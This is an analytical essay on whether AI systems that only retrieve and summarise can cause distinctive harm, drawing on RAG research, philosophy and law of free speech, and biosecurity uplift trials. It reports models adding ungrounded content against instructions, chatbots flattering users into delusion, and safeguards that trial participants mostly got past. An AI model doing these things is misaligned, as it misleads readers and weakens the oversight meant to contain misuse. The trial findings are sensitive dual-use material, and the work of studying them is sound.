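# Risks of AI systems that only retrieve and summarise information

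## What it means for an AI system only to retrieve and summarise

Some AI systems only find documents, summarise them and answer questions. A person types a question, the system searches a collection such as the web or a company's files, and a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text word by word) writes a reply from the results. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system does not buy, send or delete anything. A person reads the reply and decides what to do with it, so many people regard such systems as safe, or at least no more dangerous than a search engine or a library.

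Most people probably meet this kind of AI in Google Search. AI Overviews, the generated text that Google places above its links, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by May 2026, and AI Mode, which answers in a running conversation, had passed 1 billion within a year of its launch. Both figures come from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*. By July Google had joined the two features into a single search experience, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Google's separate chatbot, the Gemini app, passed a billion monthly users in October, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. These are Google's own counts, and they must overlap a good deal. The figure for AI Overviews presumably includes people who never asked for a summary but found one above their results.

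### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone asks whether potatoes that have turned green are safe to eat. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) built a fairly standard test system for their experiments in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*. It would process the question as follows.

The collection is English Wikipedia, which the researchers cut into 20,464,398 paragraphs, each treated as one document. A search component called the retriever ranks the paragraphs by relevance to the question. An and colleagues used BM25, an old and strong method that compares words. A paragraph scores higher if it contains "green" and "potatoes", and rare words count more than common ones. Dense retrievers instead turn the question and each paragraph into lists of numbers that roughly represent meaning, so they could find a paragraph on solanine, the toxin that builds up in green potatoes, even if it never uses the word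 "green". Both kinds of retriever pass on only the top k documents. This system sets k at five, so it doesn't use the other twenty million paragraphs to answer the question.

The software then joins three pieces of text: an instruction, the five paragraphs and the question. A typical instruction reads "Answer the following question. You should only use the following documents." The language model takes the whole as its input and writes the reply. In symbols:

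r = G(i, D_k, q)

Here q is the question, D_k is the set of k documents that the retriever ranked highest, i is the instruction, G is the language model (G for generator) and r is the reply. Without retrieval the formula becomes r = G(i′, q), where i′ is a different instruction, and the model can draw only on what it learned in training.

G is the same model in both formulas, and retrieval gives it extra material without removing what it learned in training. The restriction to the documents is an English sentence in i, which the model may or may not follow. In a sample of harmful replies that models had written from harmless documents, An and colleagues found that the models frequently added knowledge from their training, although the instruction forbade it. Because the sample was chosen for its harmful replies, it can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, but it does show that the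 instruction does not reliably keep models to the documents.

Such additions may be true. The reply about potatoes might correctly say that boiling does not destroy solanine, even though none of the five paragraphs mentions boiling. Researchers call a statement grounded if the cited source fully supports it, so this remark is true but ungrounded. A reader cannot tell that it is ungrounded without opening the source.

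### How much different systems add

Systems that people call "just search" or "just summaries" differ widely in how much of the final text they generate. The table lists them from least to most.

| System | What the user receives | What the system adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked links | A list of pages | The order |
| Extracted snippet | A sentence or two copied from one page | The choice of passage |
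| AI summary | New prose drawn from several pages | The wording, the selection and the links between sources |
| Assistant over a company's documents | Answers from contracts, policies, emails and reports | The same, across files that perhaps nobody has read side by side |
| Long research report | Many pages with citations | The choice of what to look for next, the weighing of evidence and the conclusions |
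| Oracle | An answer to any question | Possibly the entire content of the answer |

The largest step among existing products is probably from snippets to AI summaries, which a model writes from retrieved sources and which appear above those sources or in place of them. A snippet reproduces text that someone else wrote, while a summary consists of new sentences written in response to the user's query. The ADM+S Centre's *Google AI Overview framing the future of search* (2026), an Australian study of more than 600 articles about AI Overviews, similarly describes the search engine's role as gatekeeper as becoming "generative, rather than indexical". Readers who use an index judge the pages it points to, but part of that judging has already been done when they read generated text.

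The last row, the oracle, differs in kind from the others. An oracle is an AI system, possibly far more capable than people, that only answers questions. The term comes from discussions of hypothetical superhuman AI. An oracle need not retrieve anything, since it might work out answers that no document contains. It is in the table because "it only answers questions" is an everyday description of a harmless system, and that description fits an oracle as fully as it fits a search box.

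### Three limits in one word

Saying that a system "only" retrieves and summarises can mean three different things: that it takes no actions and just outputs text on a screen, that its output contains nothing that wasn't already in the sources, or that it has no goals and so does not favour one outcome in the world over another. It is easy to establish one of these limits and then reason as if all three held.

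The usual categories of AI system are based on the limit on action. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. Tool AI computes and displays results for a person to use but does not act on them, just as a route planner shows a route but does not drive the car. An oracle counts as tool AI by this distinction, although writers disagree about whether a very capable one would have goals of its own.

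An email summariser that condenses each message to a single line respects all three limits. If it also archives the newsletters it has condensed, it takes actions, even though every line it writes still comes from the messages. Google's Daily Brief departs in the other direction. It draws on a user's inbox, calendar and task list to produce a morning digest, and Pichai stressed that it goes beyond summarising: it also sets priorities and suggests next steps. No email in the inbox contains the judgement that the landlord's message matters more than the bank's. As a digest, Daily Brief leaves the doing to the user, and yet it adds something new. (Google calls it an agent, which by the definition above it barely is. Product names are a poor guide here.)

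AI Overviews come closer to adding nothing, since Google builds them from web pages, but they can still combine a figure from one page with a condition from another into a sentence that appears on neither. Some have also been plainly wrong, such as the one that advised putting glue on pizza. Overviews do stay within the limit on action, because they only display text above the links and cannot, for example, book a table. There is little reason to think that the generated text serves any goal of the model's own. Google does have goals, however, and Pichai presented it as a success that the AI features lead people to search more. A system without goals can still reflect the goals of the company that tunes it.

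A forecasting system violates the limit on novelty. Suppose one reads the day's news and answers questions with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March. The system moves no money, but it produces an estimate that appears in none of the articles, and a forecaster that could only repeat published numbers would be of little use. It is less clear whether the system has goals. Its developers would train it by scoring its forecasts against events, which gives it a kind of target, and people dispute whether such a target amounts to a goal.

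### What the product does and what the model can do

"Only retrieves" describes how a company has deployed a model, and is weak evidence about what the model could do in another setting. For example, Gemini models write the answers in Google Search, and Gemini 3.5 also powers Gemini Spark, an assistant that works around the clock on Google's servers, "taking action on your behalf", as Pichai put it. Paying customers can use Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October 2026, in both AI Mode and the Gemini app, according to Rijo. Whether a model only answers or also acts depends mostly on the software around it, including the tools it can call and the permissions the developer has granted. A developer can change those without retraining the model.

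Some critics would say that a language model only ever retrieves, whatever a company builds around it. The best-known version of this view is in Subbarao Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). Kambhampati argues that, while a database returns exactly what someone stored, a language model reconstructs likely text word by word from patterns in its training data. He calls this approximate retrieval. On his account, it explains both why the output can look original and why it is often wrong. If he is right, it is at least roughly true that every language model can produce errors and new mixtures of existing material, but not new solutions.

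Kambhampati supported the claim with experiments. His group gave models problems from Blocks World, a standard exercise in which a planner must stack blocks into a required arrangement one move at a time. GPT-4 solved about 30%. The group then renamed the objects and actions without changing the logic. GPT-4's score collapsed, as one would expect if it worked by recalling similar text. Ordinary planning programs have no trouble with the change.

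The same group qualified this picture in September 2024, when *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported tests of o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The model solved 97.8% of 600 small Blocks World problems, against 62.6% for the best conventional model. On the disguised version, where no conventional model had reached 5%, it solved 52.8%, and it solved 37.3% when the researchers made a new disguise from random strings. It was still far from reliable, solving under a quarter of 110 longer problems that each needed at least 20 moves. But Valmeekam and colleagues now described the earlier models as approximate retrievers and wrote that o1 seemed to be "trained to be an approximate reasoner".

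Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, held the stronger view for longer. On the Big Technology Podcast in March 2025, he said language models have enormous memory and retrieval ability but cannot invent solutions to new problems. In a later conversation in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he makes the narrower claim that a "pure" language model does no search, while some systems that are no longer pure generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best.

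A result from May 2026 is hard to reconcile with the stronger view. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A suitably rescaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant and the term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. An internal model at OpenAI produced a proof that he was wrong (OpenAI, 2026). It showed that for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed δ can be 0.014. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose and says it was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem. Nine outside mathematicians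 checked the argument and published a shorter and somewhat more general version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

The retrieval view has some support here. The proof replaces the number system behind Erdős's grid with richer ones from algebraic number theory, using tools that specialists in that field knew well. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the use of these tools on this problem appears to be new, but quotes OpenAI's own Sébastien Bubeck as conceding that the model invented nothing "fundamentally new". The conclusion, however, was not in the existing literature, which suggested the opposite. As OpenAI notes, earlier work had shown that the conjecture does hold for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. If "retrieval" is defined broadly enough to include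 this proof, the word no longer implies that the output was available beforehand, and that implication was what made it reassuring.

LeCun could reply that the OpenAI model was not a pure language model. He may well be right, but that is little reassurance about products, since companies have been selling reasoning models since 2024. An AI Overview about green potatoes may still involve no original thought, but one cannot infer a limit on novelty just from the fact that a language model wrote the text.

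### Distinctive compared with what

A stalker can use even a telephone directory to do harm, so hardly anyone would claim that a system that gives information is completely harmless. The more serious claim is that such systems do no *distinctive* harm, which is meaningful only if they are compared with something else.

One way to assess a system that only retrieves and summarises is to compare it with a search engine. The relevant measure is marginal risk, which is the risk with the system minus the risk when people have only the tools they already had. If an assistant gives a would-be poisoner information they could have found in ten minutes of searching, the marginal risk is close to zero, however unpleasant the answer is.

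A system that only retrieves and summarises can also be compared with an agent, to see how much danger remains without the ability to act. It cannot itself delete a company's files by mistake, as an agent could. But it can give a wrong drug dose in a summary, and a patient can follow it. A search tool that only listed links would not have written that sentence.

The two comparisons suit different decisions. A company that wants to put generated answers above its search results needs to know what risks they add to those of the links below. A legislator drafting rules for agents needs the comparison with agents to decide whether to exempt systems that only answer questions. Evidence on one comparison does not settle the other, because a system could be much safer than an agent but still considerably more dangerous than a page of links.

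## The argument that information alone does no harm

People who regard such systems as harmless rarely spell out why. Their remarks add up to what one can call the harmlessness argument, which has four premises:

1. Availability: people can find whatever the system tells them without using it.
2. Fidelity: a summary adds nothing to its sources.
3. Choice: any harm passes through a person who decides freely what to do with the answer, and who could have checked it.
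4. No goals: the system wants nothing.

The conclusion is that a system which only retrieves and summarises does no distinctive harm.

Availability and fidelity concern the comparison with a search engine. If both hold, the system gives the reader nothing that a page of links would not. Choice and the lack of goals relate more to the comparison with an agent, which can do damage before any person has decided anything. Choice is also more important than the other premises. If it held without exception, the conclusion would stand even if availability and fidelity both failed, because new or garbled information would do no harm until somebody freely acted on it, and that person would be responsible for the result.

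### Who defends the premises

LeCun has given the plainest statement of the availability premise. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he said that a language model does not help anyone build a biological or chemical weapon if they already have a search engine and a library. He added that instructions are the easy part, and that 50 experienced engineers with precise steps for building a rocket engine would still blow up a dozen before one worked. In its strongest form, the premise is that the text was already available and that lack of text was not what held people back. LeCun was describing the studies of early 2024, and newer trials of uplift (how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the internet alone) could overturn his reading. In the same interview, he accepted some limits on what models produce, as there are limits to free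 speech.

Hardly anyone openly defends fidelity, the claim that a summary is faithful to its sources. People mostly assume it when they call a product "just summaries". In the best version of the claim, a careful reader could have drawn every statement in the summary from the sources, even if the wording differs, so the system only saves time. Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval only partly supports this, because it also predicts errors.

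The most developed support for the claim that human choices stand between information and harm comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a future with advanced AI in which control stays mainly with people and organisations. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), describes a long causal chain between what AI can do and its effects on society, with many points at which people can step in. For phishing, for example, the best defences according to their earlier essay *AI safety is not a model property* are email scanners and lists of blocked addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. On this view, text does no harm until someone acts on it, such as by sending an email or by mixing or swallowing a substance, and a filter,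 a law or a change of mind can still prevent the harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept the harmlessness argument as a whole. They agree that people can misuse AI, and the guide says that some effects of chatbots that flatter their users, including "AI psychosis", surprised most observers. A defender of premise 3 can use their causal account but can't cite them as supporting the conclusion.

LeCun also defends premise 4. He argued in the 2024 interview that a desire to dominate comes from hardwiring, which humans and baboons have and orangutans lack, and that AI systems will not have it. Margaryan (2025) claims more broadly in *AI is not an agent* that agency requires forethought, intention and the capacity to reflect on oneself, and that current machines have none of these. The premise looks fairly safe for a system that summarises web pages. But it supports the conclusion less than one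 might expect, because information can do harm even when its source has no goals, as when a wrong timetable makes people miss trains. LeCun himself warns of a harm that does not depend on AI assistants having goals. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he dismissed doomsday security scenarios at the VivaTech trade fair, then warned that everyone will get their information through AI assistants, each with its own bias, and that democracy is in trouble unless people have a variety of them.

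### Free choices and broken causal chains

Philosophers and lawyers were arguing about premise 3 long before computers existed. The best-known example is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought the law should let the press circulate the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but could punish a speaker who delivers it, perhaps in the same words, to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* interprets the difference as whether there is time for discussion before the harm occurs, since newspaper readers can think and hear the other side in a way the crowd cannot.

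Mill thought that the newspaper version could still do harm, but that the benefits of open argument justified it. Riley (2005), in *J. S. Mill's doctrine of freedom of expression*, similarly interprets Mill as saying that expression is conduct that affects other people, and that society should generally leave it alone but may restrict it when the damage is severe. So Mill supports premise 3 only when the listener has time to reflect and somebody can answer back.

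An AI summary seems to meet the condition about time better than the one about reply. The reader is not in a mob and can usually wait an hour or a day before acting. But a summary is harder to reply to than a newspaper, which prints the same words for everyone, so that the corn dealer can read them and write to the editor. A generated answer may appear once, on one screen, and the people who could have contradicted it never learn that it existed. Readers who open the links beside the answer get the nearest thing to a reply.

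The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated the premise more exactly in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They asked when a later event stops an earlier actor from counting as the cause of a harm. In one example, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. If an ordinary breeze carries the flames into the forest, the man caused the forest fire, but if the flames are dying down and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. The stranger's act breaks the causal chain because it is free, deliberate and informed.

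This test clears an assistant of causing harm in the case that people usually have in mind. A poisoner who asks which garden plants are toxic and uses the accurate answer knows what they are doing. A patient who swallows ten times the right dose because a summary misplaced a decimal point also acts freely and deliberately, but does not know the correct dose. A nine-year-old who follows a dangerous suggestion may be acting deliberately too, but few people would call that a free and informed decision. By Hart and Honoré's own standard, neither the patient's act nor the child's breaks the causal chain between the assistant's output and the harm.

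Hart and Honoré also recognised that people can be responsible for harm that, in this strict sense, somebody else caused. One person may induce another to do wrong, or may provide an opportunity for it. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief came in and stole jewellery. Although the thief had acted freely, the decorator had to pay because he owed the client a duty to guard against theft. If another person's free choice does not always remove responsibility, one also has to ask what the provider of an answer owes to the people it might affect, which premise 3 does not address.

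### Reasons and means

In "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon turned the intuition behind premise 3 into a limit on government. Scanlon's Millian Principle bars the state from restricting expression on the grounds of two kinds of harm: the harm people suffer merely by coming to hold false beliefs, and the harm caused by acts whose only connection with the expression is that it led the listener to think them worth doing. Scanlon based the principle on autonomy, arguing that people who see themselves as equal and rational could not accept a state that decides which arguments reach them. Under such a state, they could no longer rely on their own judgement about what to believe or whether to obey a law.

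The principle concerns harms that "would not occur but for certain acts of expression", so it assumes that expression can be among the causes of harm. It restricts which harms governments may use as a justification, but it does not imply that information is harmless.

It also protects less than it first appears to. Scanlon distinguished giving people reasons to act from giving them the means to do what they already wanted to do. As an example of giving means, he imagined a misanthropic inventor who has found a way for anyone to make nerve gas at home from household materials. Scanlon thought the state could forbid the inventor to hand out the recipe, just as it could forbid handing out cans of the gas. Yet the recipe harms nobody until someone freely chooses to follow it, fully aware of its purpose, so the exception covers the case where premise 3 ought to be strongest.

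Much of what people ask an assistant for is means, such as how to do something, where to get it, or how much to use. Plain facts are harder to classify. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 21: Scanlon’s “A Theory of Freedom of Expression”*, a set of teaching notes, considers someone who tells a robber about a particular bank's lax security. This information gives the robber a reason to choose that bank and also helps in robbing it. The notes also ask whether an adviser is really less responsible for a robbery than the driver of the getaway car. A retrieval system mostly supplies facts like the one about the bank, so Scanlon's distinction between reasons and means will often fail to classify its answers.

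By the end of the 1970s Scanlon had given up the principle in its strict form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did so partly because he saw that listeners have an interest in accurate information, so restricting fraudulent claims can be compatible with their autonomy. He came to weigh the interests of speakers, their audiences and bystanders. In *Comment on Shiffrin’s Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* (2011), Scanlon describes the right to free speech as a limit on government policy that people think is necessary to protect certain important values. On that approach, false information about a dosage gets no special protection.

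### The *Hit Man* case

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), an American court considered a case similar to that of Scanlon's inventor. In March 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Mildred's former husband, Lawrence Horn, had hired Perry because he wanted the $2 million that Trevor had received in settlement for a paralysing injury. Police found in Perry's apartment a copy of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers published by Paladin Enterprises. Judge Luttig's opinion matches more than a dozen of the book's instructions with things Perry did, from how he found a client to how he disposed of the weapon.

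The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. For the purposes of the early ruling, Paladin conceded that it had meant to attract and assist criminals, that it knew they would use the book to plan murders, and that it had assisted Perry. It relied entirely on the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution. The trial court agreed with Paladin, on the ground that the book "merely advocates or teaches murder" without inciting anyone to it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

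The appeals court reversed the decision. Luttig held that the First Amendment protects abstract advocacy of lawbreaking but does not bar a claim against someone who sets out to help criminals and supplies them with instructions. He relied on earlier cases in which courts had made much the same distinction as Scanlon. In one, about tax protest seminars, the speaker could invoke free speech for his general attacks on the tax laws, but not for helping people prepare false returns. The appeals court did not treat Perry's free choice to kill three people as settling whether Paladin was liable.

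The ruling would still be a weak precedent against an ordinary AI company. Luttig warned that the First Amendment may in some contexts rule out liability for "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse information, since people who publish to large and varied audiences could not accept that risk. A company that answers questions for the general public can foresee some misuse, but it presumably does not intend any and would be unlikely to concede that it did. The case against Paladin also never reached a jury. IBPA, an association of independent publishers, reports in *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case* that the Supreme Court declined to review the decision and that Paladin's insurer then chose not to risk a trial. Paladin withdrew the book. The decision also had legal critics, including Akselrud (1999), whose *Hit Man* called it a mistake.

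### Shared responsibility and harm without a wrongdoer

Nobody would call Lawrence Horn innocent just because he fired no shot and Perry could have refused his money. One person's responsibility need not reduce another's, so Perry can be fully to blame for killing three people and Horn fully to blame for paying him to do it. Horn intended the deaths, whereas an assistant intends nothing, but the people who build and sell the software do have intentions, and they can also be careless. The decorator in *Stansbie* was held liable for carelessness even though he did not want his client to be robbed.

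Something can also cause harm without being to blame for it. If a hospital thermometer reads two degrees low and a nurse misses a fever, the thermometer is part of the cause. Blaming it would make no sense, but the hospital still replaces it. Similarly, even if premise 3 is right about who deserves blame, it gives no reason to leave a system as it is.

This matters more when a system has as many users as AI Overviews. If just one in a million of them wanted to injure somebody, that would make about 2,500 people. Each of them would choose freely, and yet the number who succeeded might depend on what the system told them. (Whether it does depend on that is a question about marginal risk, which free choice cannot answer.)

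In some cases, nobody freely chooses to do wrong. The patient with the misplaced decimal point is both the person who acts and the person who is harmed. If a summary falsely states that a local doctor has a criminal conviction, patients who go elsewhere do nothing wrong, but the doctor loses their business through no choice of his or her own and may never see the false statement. Defamation law exists for such cases. Children are another exception, and so perhaps are people whose delusions are fed by a flattering chatbot, since it is doubtful how freely they decide. Reports of such delusions mostly concern long conversations with companion and general chatbots, so they bear less directly on search summaries.

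Premise 3 also includes the claim that the reader could have checked. This is nearly always true, in one sense, of a system that cites its sources. But people ask a question because they do not know the answer, so they can't easily tell which sentences need checking. They also use a summary to avoid reading the documents, and verifying every line would leave them with very little time saved. In the doctor's case, the ability to check helps only if the reader uses it.

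### What restrictions cost

A defender could accept all of this and still oppose restrictions on information, because restrictions also do harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that limits on what AI companies may release burden the makers of tools instead of the criminals who misuse them. Such limits can also deprive the public of beneficial uses to stop a small number of bad actors.

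Their historical examples are apt. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version, which covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, arguing that criminals would use it to hide their communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters wore the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, so it would have been a serious mistake to judge it only by its possible misuses.

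Even a ban on speech that nobody would defend can have such costs, because laws are often vague and officials make mistakes, so people also keep quiet about things they have every right to say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a chilling effect and notes that some theorists would therefore have the law forbid only some harmful speech, for instance by punishing only intentional assistance. It also describes the fear that governments will use such powers against their opponents. Refusals by the model itself raise a related problem. A nurse and a poisoner can type the same question about an overdose, and *AI safety is not a model property* argues that a model that cannot tell them apart will both miss misuse and refuse innocent requests.

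It is less obvious whose freedom is at stake when a model writes the answer. Some theories of free speech rest on the speaker's interest in expressing convictions, and these give little protection to a system that, according to premise 4, wants nothing. Theories that rest on listeners' interests apply much better. A person who wants to read about poisons has the same claim to do so whether a librarian or a language model finds the page. But listeners need accurate information, so correcting an error such as a misplaced decimal point is not censorship. It serves their interest as much as access to a right answer does.

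The reply from free expression is therefore about remedies, and those who make it accept that information can do harm. It is most persuasive against withholding true and widely useful facts because a few people might abuse them. Much of premise 3 holds in those cases. An adult who has accurate information and time to think, and still decides to do wrong, bears the main responsibility, and it is often better to put safeguards at a later step between the answer and the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, suggest better screening of synthetic-biology orders, which would help whether or not the customer had consulted an AI system. How well this works depends on how many obstacles remain after the answer is given. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so safeguards can be placed at several points. Scanlon's inventor leaves no such points, because everyone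 already has the ingredients at home. Safeguards aimed at wrongdoers also do not protect a patient who trusts a wrong answer.

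## Whether an AI assistant adds to what a search engine already gives

Researchers can test the availability premise, including LeCun's claim that a lack of text was never what held people back, by giving some people an AI system and others only the internet. Most of the trials so far concern biology, where a successful attack could kill very many people.

### How public facts can still be dangerous

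*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or could spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The paper catalogues such risks without estimating how common they are. The definition excludes false information, such as a wrong drug dose, whose dangers Bostrom thought mostly obvious.

A blueprint for a nuclear weapon is an information hazard, and so is the recipe of Scanlon's inventor. In both cases the danger comes from people learning something they could not have known otherwise. But Bostrom also describes what he calls an attention hazard, which can arise even when the facts are already published. There are countless ways to do harm, so someone who wants to do it has to search for the few that are likely to work, and anything that points to those few shortens the search. Even a public debate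 about a country's worst vulnerabilities can do this. (Suppression can draw attention too. *Spycatcher*, the rather dull memoir of a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.)

A fact can therefore be publicly available even though a reader does not know where to look for it or that it matters. Retrieval systems are designed to solve that problem, but so are ordinary search engines, so attention hazards alone do not show that an AI assistant adds anything.

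### Counting only what the system adds

The quantity of interest is marginal risk:

marginal risk = R(existing tools + AI system) − R(existing tools)

R is the expected harm, for example over a year. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues for this measure. The paper is about models that anyone can download, but it names web search as one possible baseline, and its reasoning applies equally well to an assistant. Without an agreed baseline, two researchers can both accept that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens and that this information is already on the internet, yet draw opposite conclusions about the model's risk.

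Kapoor and colleagues want anyone who warns of misuse to say who the attackers are, what risk and defences already exist, what evidence there is that the model adds to the risk, how easily society could respond, and what assumptions the warning rests on. They checked seven published misuse studies against this list and found six incomplete.

A new tool can add risk even when an older one could, in principle, already do the same thing. People could alter photographs with Photoshop long before image models existed, but Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk in models that make sexual images of real people without their consent, because the models let people with no editing skill do this.

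For deliberate attacks, one can roughly split R into three factors: the number of people who try (N), the chance that each succeeds (p) and the harm that a success does (H). If the system changes only the chance of success, from p₀ to p₁, then

marginal risk = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

Uplift trials try to estimate p₀ and p₁, or related quantities. They do not measure H, and they provide little evidence about whether a system also raises N by suggesting attacks people would not have thought of. Researchers often report the ratio p₁/p₀, which can be misleading because a doubling from one in a million to two in a million adds far less than a doubling from 20% to 40%.

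The formula also shows why the control group in such a trial needs internet access. If the control group had nothing, the chatbot group would do better at almost any task, but so would a group with Wikipedia. The trial would then measure the value of having any information at all.

Keeping AI out of the control group has become harder now that search engines write summaries themselves. A control group that searched the way most people do today would be partly using AI, so in one of the trials below the researchers blocked AI Overviews on the group's devices and network. In another, the control group used Google's "Web" tab, which leaves the Overviews out. The choice of baseline year also matters, because if researchers compare each new model only with the previous year's tools, each gain may look small while the total keeps growing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore measures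 uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023.

### The largest laboratory trial

The studies LeCun had in mind in March 2024 supported him. OpenAI asked 50 biology experts and 50 students to plan the steps of a biological attack, half with GPT-4 and half with only the internet. RAND, an American research organisation, compared attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that OpenAI found at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain in accuracy, and that RAND found no significant difference in the plans' viability. But both studies used models that are now very old, and both assessed only what people wrote, so neither could show whether anyone could carry out the work.

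*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 novices in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

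The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. A panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% would do so with AI and 12% without.

This result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. It is weaker evidence that they made no difference. The ratio of the two success rates is

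(4/77) ÷ (5/76) ≈ 0.79

which would mean that AI slightly lowered the chance of success. But only nine people succeeded in total, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. By the researchers' own calculation, a trial with so few successes had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves somewhat less trust than the comparison they had registered in advance. It puts the ratio for the core tasks at 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a probability of about 78% that AI helped at all. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, these ratios give:

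| Ratio | Implied success rate with AI |
|---|---|
| 0.69 (lower bound) | 4.6% |
| 1.32 (central estimate) | 8.7% |
| 2.35 (upper bound) | 15.5% |

So the trial does not rule out a rise from 6.6% to about 15%, or nearly nine more successes for every hundred people who try. These figures are approximate because the 6.6% comes from only five people. The trial is also consistent with the forecasters' expectation that AI would multiply the success rate by 27/12, or 2.25, which lies just inside the interval. Their clearer mistake was to overestimate how many novices would finish in either group.

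Other results also suggested that the AI helped modestly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the four tasks after the first into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People who get further might finish if they had more than eight weeks.

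Translating such figures into marginal risk takes a further judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. It makes sense that the second number is smaller, because a novice's success at the laboratory tasks is only one part of p, and some potential attackers are not novices. Hong's results make a fivefold uplift very unlikely for mid-2025 models.

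### Tasks on a computer

A trial published in the same month had very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, from multiple-choice questions to long assignments that involved programming. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts who had used the internet but no AI had scores on four of the eight sets of tasks, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of those four.

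The trial has weaknesses. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy did all the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 with programming experience did the long assignments, typically one each. All of them knew whether they had been given AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so "better than experts" is generous. But even the bottom of the interval is a large effect, and the control group had hours to search the same internet.

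Much of the knowledge these tasks require is presumably published, yet people with a search engine and plenty of time mostly failed to find it, understand it or apply it. This is a serious problem for the availability premise. Anthropic's explanation is that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading pages, and that a website cannot help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. An assistant can tell the reader which page applies to their case, or answer a question they have after reading it.

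Zhang and colleagues found that models answering alone often beat novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting as much out of the models as they could have. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

### Knowing and doing

The usual explanation for the contrast between the two trials is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words. An experienced biologist, for example, can see that something has gone wrong in a dish before being able to say what. LeCun's example of rocket engineers who have precise instructions and still blow up a dozen engines illustrates the same idea.

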